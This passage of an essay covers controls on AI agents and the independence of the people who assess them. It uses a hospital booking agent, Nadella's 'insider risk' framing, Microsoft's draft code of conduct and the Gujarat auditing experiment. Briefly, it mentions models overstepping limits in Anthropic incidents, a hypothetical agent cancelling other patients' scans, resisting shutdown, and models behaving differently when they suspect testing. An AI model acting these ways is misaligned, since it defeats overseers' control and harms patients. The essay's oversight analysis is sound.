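If tests cannot establish how an agent will behave, the hospital can limit what the agent is able to do. In an October 2026 essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommends that companies treat frontier models as they treat powerful insiders, meaning people such as employees who have legitimate access and could do damage. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He does not assume that models are malicious.

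Companies already give each employee an identity, limit what they can access and record what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model. He says a company should decide for itself what a model can access, an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, and no model should be responsible for checking its own work. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

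This approach treats the AI system as an actor without shifting responsibility away from the organisations that use it, as Ryan feared. Nadella writes that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the company using the model of responsibility. If the booking agent cancels the wrong scan, the hospital has to explain why the agent was able to cancel it.

Anthropic's incidents support the case for outside controls. The models were told that there was no internet access, but nothing enforced this, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in such controls. Nine days after Nadella's essay, Riley (2026) reported on the company's new products for this purpose in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*.

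The comparison with employees has limits. An employee who steals can lose a job, a reputation or her freedom, and most people take that into account. A company cannot count on such penalties to deter a model. Employers also reduce fraud by having one person check another's work, but two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. To address this, Nadella recommends that no important outcome depend on a single model.

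### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft had taken a different approach a month earlier, on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft code that sets behavioural boundaries for its in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long and should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

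Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task it cannot complete within the rules instead of working around them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence on whether its models will follow it.

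| | Treating the model as an insider | Code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | What the model is able to do | What the model tends to do |
| Who applies it | The organisation that uses the model | The developer, mainly through training |
| Models it can cover | Any model, from any developer | Microsoft's own |
| Situations nobody foresaw | It helps only if the limits happen to block the harm | It may help, if the training carries over to new situations |
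| How to check it | Attempt forbidden actions and see whether the system blocks them | Propensity tests, which evaluation awareness can distort |

A written rule at least gives testers something definite to measure. To check the rule about failing a task, they can give a model a job that has no permitted solution and count how often it stops. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and also gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real, but it has since added one.

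Anthropic's experience also suggests that writing a rule is easier than training a model to follow it. Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If peralice's result holds up on other tasks, training had not fully achieved this in Fable 5.2.

In Hawley's terms, it is the developer that makes a commitment by publishing such a code. If Microsoft adopts the shutdown rule and one of its models then resists being switched off, the model's failure to conform means that Microsoft has not delivered what it said it would. Because customers can hold the company to a rule it has adopted, the rule gives them a better reason to trust it than a general promise of responsible AI does. They can hold it to much less if the code is only a draft.

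### Permissions for each task

The insider approach is most useful when the system's limits depend on its task. At an event in Sydney in November, Nadella said every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. The business adviser Neely (2026), who reported this in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that a brilliant analyst does not automatically get authority over a company's treasury account, because capability and delegation are separate questions.

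If the hospital gives the booking agent a clerk's login, it has to trust the agent with everything a clerk can do. It could instead divide the job up:

| Task | Permission | What the hospital still trusts the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find patients who need a scan | Read the notes of stroke patients discharged in the past month | Pick the right patients |
| Book the scan | Fill empty slots | Choose a suitable date |
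| Tell the patient | Send one of three approved letters | Send it to the right person |
| Free a slot when none is empty | Send a request to a named clerk, who decides | Describe both patients' needs accurately |

The clerk's login left the X in "A trusts B to do X" almost unlimited. The permissions narrow X to four specific expectations, and the hospital can test each of them much as it tested the stroke detector. It no longer needs to know how likely the agent is to cancel other people's scans, because the agent cannot cancel them. This protection also works equally well whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested.

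The hospital now depends on the software that enforces the permissions and on whoever can change them. It can test the software by attempting each forbidden action. It can also require two administrators to approve any change to the permissions, and make the permissions expire unless someone renews them.

Permissions that are harmless separately may be harmful together. An agent that can read medical notes and write its own letters could send one patient's diagnosis to another, so the table allows only approved letters. Whenever the hospital adds a permission, it should review all of the agent's permissions together. The clerk who decides on cancellations should see the patients' records as well as the agent's request, because the request might leave out something important.

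Human approval takes time. If the agent makes 400 bookings a day, a clerk who spends a minute checking each one will need almost seven hours, and a tired clerk may start to approve everything. It makes more sense to require approval for the few actions that are hard to reverse and to check a sample of the rest. An hourly limit can also help. If the agent can send no more than 50 letters an hour, a fault that a clerk notices within an hour will affect at most 50 patients.

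Some jobs are harder to divide up. An agent that repairs the hospital's computer network at night may need nearly as much access as a senior engineer, and nobody can list in advance every action a repair will require. The hospital could give the agent read-only access to diagnose faults and have an engineer approve each repair, which would slow the response. If it wants the agent to make repairs alone, it will have to depend on evidence about the agent's propensities and on backups that the agent cannot reach.

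## Why relying on a certificate means trusting the assessor

A hospital that cannot run its own tests relies on a certificate. A laboratory has certified that version 4.2 of the stroke detector flags at least 95% of main-artery blockages. The hospital has not seen the test scans or the blockages the detector missed. It believes the figure because it trusts the laboratory to have chosen suitable scans, run the right version and counted honestly. The laboratory is also an actor, since it makes choices and can break commitments. A hospital that relies on a capability certificate therefore still has to trust an actor, but that actor is the assessor rather than the supplier.

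The hospital can still benefit from trusting the laboratory instead of the supplier. It has to trust the laboratory only to run one kind of test properly, which is much less than it would have to trust the supplier to do. A laboratory also tests many products, so its record is easier to learn about, and it is supposed to have no stake in the result.

A certificate loses much of its value if the assessor is sometimes careless. Suppose 70% of products are sound, and a proper test passes 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. About 4% of certified products will then be unsound. If the assessor passes one product in five without properly testing it, the figure rises to about 11%, and buyers cannot tell which certificates followed a proper test.

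### Who checks the assessor?

Accreditation bodies check assessors, and other organisations check the accreditation bodies. The EU's version of this chain comes mainly from *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008).

| Who checks | Whom or what they check | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or certifier | The stroke detector or its maker | Test results, or procedures and records |
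| National accreditation body, such as Ireland's INAB | The laboratory or certifier | Competence and impartiality for a stated kind of work |
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | The national accreditation body | Its structure, staff and procedures |
| National government | The national accreditation body | Whether it still meets the legal requirements |
| European Commission and national governments | The system of peer evaluation | Whether the rules are sound and the system works |

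Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011, which lists methods such as interviews, unannounced visits and "witnessing", in which the accreditation body watches the assessor at work. The assessor must arrange witnessing on request, and its contracts must give the accreditation body access to clients' sites where necessary. The International Accreditation Forum's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) added mandatory rules for witnessing certifiers of management systems. Witnessing reveals more than paperwork does, but auditors may take more care than usual when they know they are being watched.

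Accreditation bodies then evaluate each other. In the EU, the organisation that runs these peer evaluations must publish the results, and national authorities must accept certificates issued under any accreditation body that has passed. Worldwide, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) replaced the International Accreditation Forum and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026, and it also relies on peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011.

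Peer evaluators know the work well, but they may have the same blind spots as those they evaluate. They have a reason to be strict, because one weak member could discredit the others' certificates, but also a reason to be lenient, because their peers will later evaluate them.

In the EU, the chain ends with governments. Each country appoints one accreditation body, gives it public authority and must correct its failures. Nobody accredits the government, so citizens who distrust it have to turn to courts, journalists and elections. The link to government is looser elsewhere. In the US, several private accreditation bodies compete. One of them, ANAB, uses peer assessment to show that it meets ISO/IEC 17011, according to ANSI's *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011*.

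Only the first link involves examining the detector. The higher links make the laboratory's work more likely to be good in general, but a laboratory can pass every check and still make a mistake with version 4.2. ISO/IEC 17011 therefore forbids assessors to use the accreditation symbol in a way that implies the accreditation body has approved a product. Official status doesn't guarantee a good audit either, since the certifier in the Poly Implant Prothèse case was a notified body throughout.

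The chain of accreditation is incomplete for AI. Accreditation bodies now accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, but AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, and evaluators of frontier models have no accreditation scheme of their own.

### When the assessed company chooses and pays

In most of these schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Suppose a laboratory earns €40,000 a year from the stroke-software company, and version 4.3 narrowly fails its test. The company may go elsewhere next year if the laboratory reports the failure, but will stay if the laboratory quietly drops a few difficult scans. If the chance of being caught is 2% and exposure would cost the laboratory €500,000, the expected cost of cheating is €10,000, a quarter of the client's annual fees.

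Most laboratories still would not cheat, because their staff have professional standards. But the company needs to find only one that will, and a laboratory with a reputation for leniency will attract companies that have something to hide.

Paying for an assessment does less harm when the payer cannot choose who carries it out. Assessors pay fees to their accreditation bodies, which could create the same conflict of interest one level up. EU law reduces this risk by forbidding accreditation bodies to compete and normally requiring an assessor to apply to the one in its own country. An Irish assessor that finds its national body too strict cannot simply switch to the Spanish one.

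Financial auditing has the longest record of this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The case doesn't show how much the fees affected Andersen's judgement, because nobody can rerun the audit with a different payer. Researchers in India ran an experiment close to this.

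### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

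Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The other half had a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
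2. The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whereas factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

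To see how honest the old system was, the researchers also ordered secret back-checks at some of the factories still using it. The difference was plain in the figures for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys:

| Particulate readings at factories under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it, at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

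Auditors seem to have made up readings that would pass without attracting attention. Their fees are further evidence of this, since 24,000 rupees was well below the cost of taking and analysing all the samples at most of these factories. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories they were randomly assigned to, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A buyer who asks whether an assessor is honest should also ask who hired it for this job, because the same assessor may report honestly for one client and not for another.

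The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The fall was greatest at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just within the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not measure each part's effect experimentally, though they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But the incentives they changed are common, and in 2013 they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed those incentives for third-party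 auditors.

A medical regulator could copy the design. Companies would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign a laboratory to each detector, and a second laboratory would repeat one test in five on fresh scans. If these repeats gave a false pass a 20% chance of exposure, its expected cost to the laboratory in the earlier example would rise from €10,000 to €100,000.

Hospitals can also check a certificate against their own results. If the certificate states that a detector catches at least 95% of blockages, and the detector misses 20 of a hospital's next 150, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Either the laboratory made a mistake or the hospital's patients differ from those in the test, and the hospital needs to know which.

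Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because it requires a pool of interchangeable assessors. If only two organisations can assess whether a model helps people make biological weapons, choosing between them at random offers little protection, and the one not chosen may be the only one with the right expert.

### Access as a form of payment

Evaluators of frontier models depend on AI developers for access, even if they take no money from them. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back.

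The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI, has proposed conditions for this work in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter opposes any payment that depends on the findings, and says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also says that evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report. In light of the Gujarat results, the funding condition matters most, because an assessor whose pay doesn't depend on the findings may still hope that a favourable result will bring more work.

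The letter recommends the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as one example of suitable terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just left or are about to join. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so readers could learn of it, but not from the checklist alone.

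AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

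These examples show that conflicts could exist, not that anyone changed a finding. A complete ban on ties would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. As a compromise, two American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator who is discussing a job with Anthropic could explain how a test works and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

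### Certifying people, methods or firms

Britain had more than 500 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), but the quality of their work was unclear. The government considered three ways to improve it.

The first option was to certify or register individual professionals, who would have to show the right skills, as doctors and accountants do. This makes assessors more competent if the exam tests the right things. It could also make them more accountable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) includes codes of conduct and membership bodies in its description of professionalisation, and a body that can expel members has some power over how they behave. Certification does little for independence, as in Gujarat, where auditors had the required degrees but were not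 independent.

Another option was to certify the processes that assessors use, such as a method of testing for bias. Customers would know what to expect, and two assessors would be more likely to reach the same result. This would improve assessors' competence where a good method exists, but not their independence, since an auditor could still apply a certified method to carefully chosen data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also warned that certification could imply a consensus that does not exist and could discourage firms from updating their methods.

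The government could also have relied on accreditation. An accreditation body checks a firm's competence and impartiality, and can hold the firm accountable by suspending its accreditation. But the body needs standards to check firms against, and few existed for AI assurance.

In the roadmap, the government chose professionals as the most promising route in the near term and judged the market too immature for the other two. That order makes sense if the main problem is a shortage of skills, which assurance firms had reported. If the main problem is that clients choose their assessors, better-trained assessors will face the same temptation. That government has since left office, but a consortium took up the work and the professional body BCS is leading on professionalisation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

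Desai, whose company Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, argues for accreditation and for independent review of assessors' work. Rules requiring these would bring Schellman customers and keep out some competitors. She also praises a new offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, for which Schellman performs audits. Her argument still has merit, because nothing in the White House accord stops a firm from judging controls that it helped design.

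### Overseeing the assessors

Several other proposals would have someone oversee the assessors, or would replace them. After Enron's collapse, the US created a nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The board mainly makes auditors more accountable. The same reforms also made auditors somewhat more independent by restricting the other services they can sell to audit clients, although the listed company still pays for its audit.

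Oversight of this kind does not catch everything. Germany had a public regulator for auditors when the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. Ernst & Young had approved Wirecard's accounts for years before it emerged that €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

The EU is moving towards public oversight of those who evaluate general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports that its AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Developers and critics could use the scores to compare evaluators before the work starts. The think tank interface has recommended going further, with a full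 accreditation scheme and a rule that developers can skip outside assessment only if they search for four weeks and find no qualified evaluator.

Insurers have a different reason to want honest assessments, because they pay when an insured product fails. According to techUK, they already consider assurance when deciding what to cover. An assessor that works for an insurer is more independent of the developer, and it could become more competent as it gradually learns from claims data which tests predict losses. But it answers to the insurer instead of the public. If a policy pays out at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $10 million or $10 billion in damage. It also loses nothing from harm that never leads to a claim, as when a patient does not know that software delayed her scan.

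Another idea is to have a single body do the testing. The companion piece to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American plans for outside assessment, includes an independent or semi-independent testing body among the options. The AI industry could set one up on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. Brokers pay for FINRA, but those who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency approves its rules. An AI body built this way could afford better experts than most assessors can, and developers could not switch to a more lenient one. Without compulsory membership and a government supervisor, though, developers could leave when the body found something serious.

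No one has compared these remedies for AI experimentally, so the entries in this table are judgements based on how each would work.

| Remedy | More competent? | More independent? | More accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify professionals | Yes | Little | Somewhat, if they can lose the certificate |
| Certify processes | Yes, where a sound method exists | No | Little |
| Accredit firms | Yes | Partly, as the client usually still chooses and pays | Yes |
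| Public oversight of private auditors | Somewhat, through inspections | Partly | Yes |
| Insurer-led schemes | Yes, as claims data build up | Yes, if the insurer bears the losses | To the insurer |
| Industry body like FINRA | Yes | Only with compulsory membership and a government supervisor | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Gujarat's design | Little | Yes | Yes, through back-checks |

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. None of these remedies solves that problem. The paper's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. When Lucas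 Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. The audits also look for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass while choosing poor candidates from every group. Widening the audits' scope would make them more useful, though it would not make the auditors more competent, independent or accountable.

### Assessors without a valid test

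The back-checks in Gujarat worked because scientists agree on how to measure dust in a chimney. If the auditor's figure was far below the engineering college's, the audit was probably faulty. AI assessors often have no agreed method. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

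Suppose two honest laboratories test how often the hospital's booking agent cancels other patients' scans, before the hospital has restricted the agent's permissions. The first fills the practice schedule and sees 2 cancellations in 300 runs. The second also adds a note that the new patient is getting worse, and sees 45. Both counted correctly, but their results differ because nobody has settled which situation better represents a hospital on a busy evening. A regulator that used the second laboratory to back-check the first would wrongly conclude that the first had cheated.

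Accreditation bodies already use proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. For AI, ten laboratories could run the same agent through the same 300 scenarios. Comparing their results would expose careless work, but all ten could agree on a figure that has little to do with how the agent behaves in use.

To find out whether a test is valid, someone has to compare its results with what happens later. A laboratory could publish a prediction with each certificate, for example that an agent will cancel another patient's scan in fewer than 1% of bookings, and hospitals could report the actual rate from their records. This would test the laboratory's ability to predict, which is itself a capability. If 8 of the laboratory's first 20 agents exceeded the predicted rate, buyers would know that its test was a poor guide, even if its staff were honest.

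Until assessors have such records, they can describe the scenarios and report what the agent did in each, but decline to certify that the agent is safe. Assessors who decline lose a fee, which is another reason not to let the company that wants the certificate choose the assessor.
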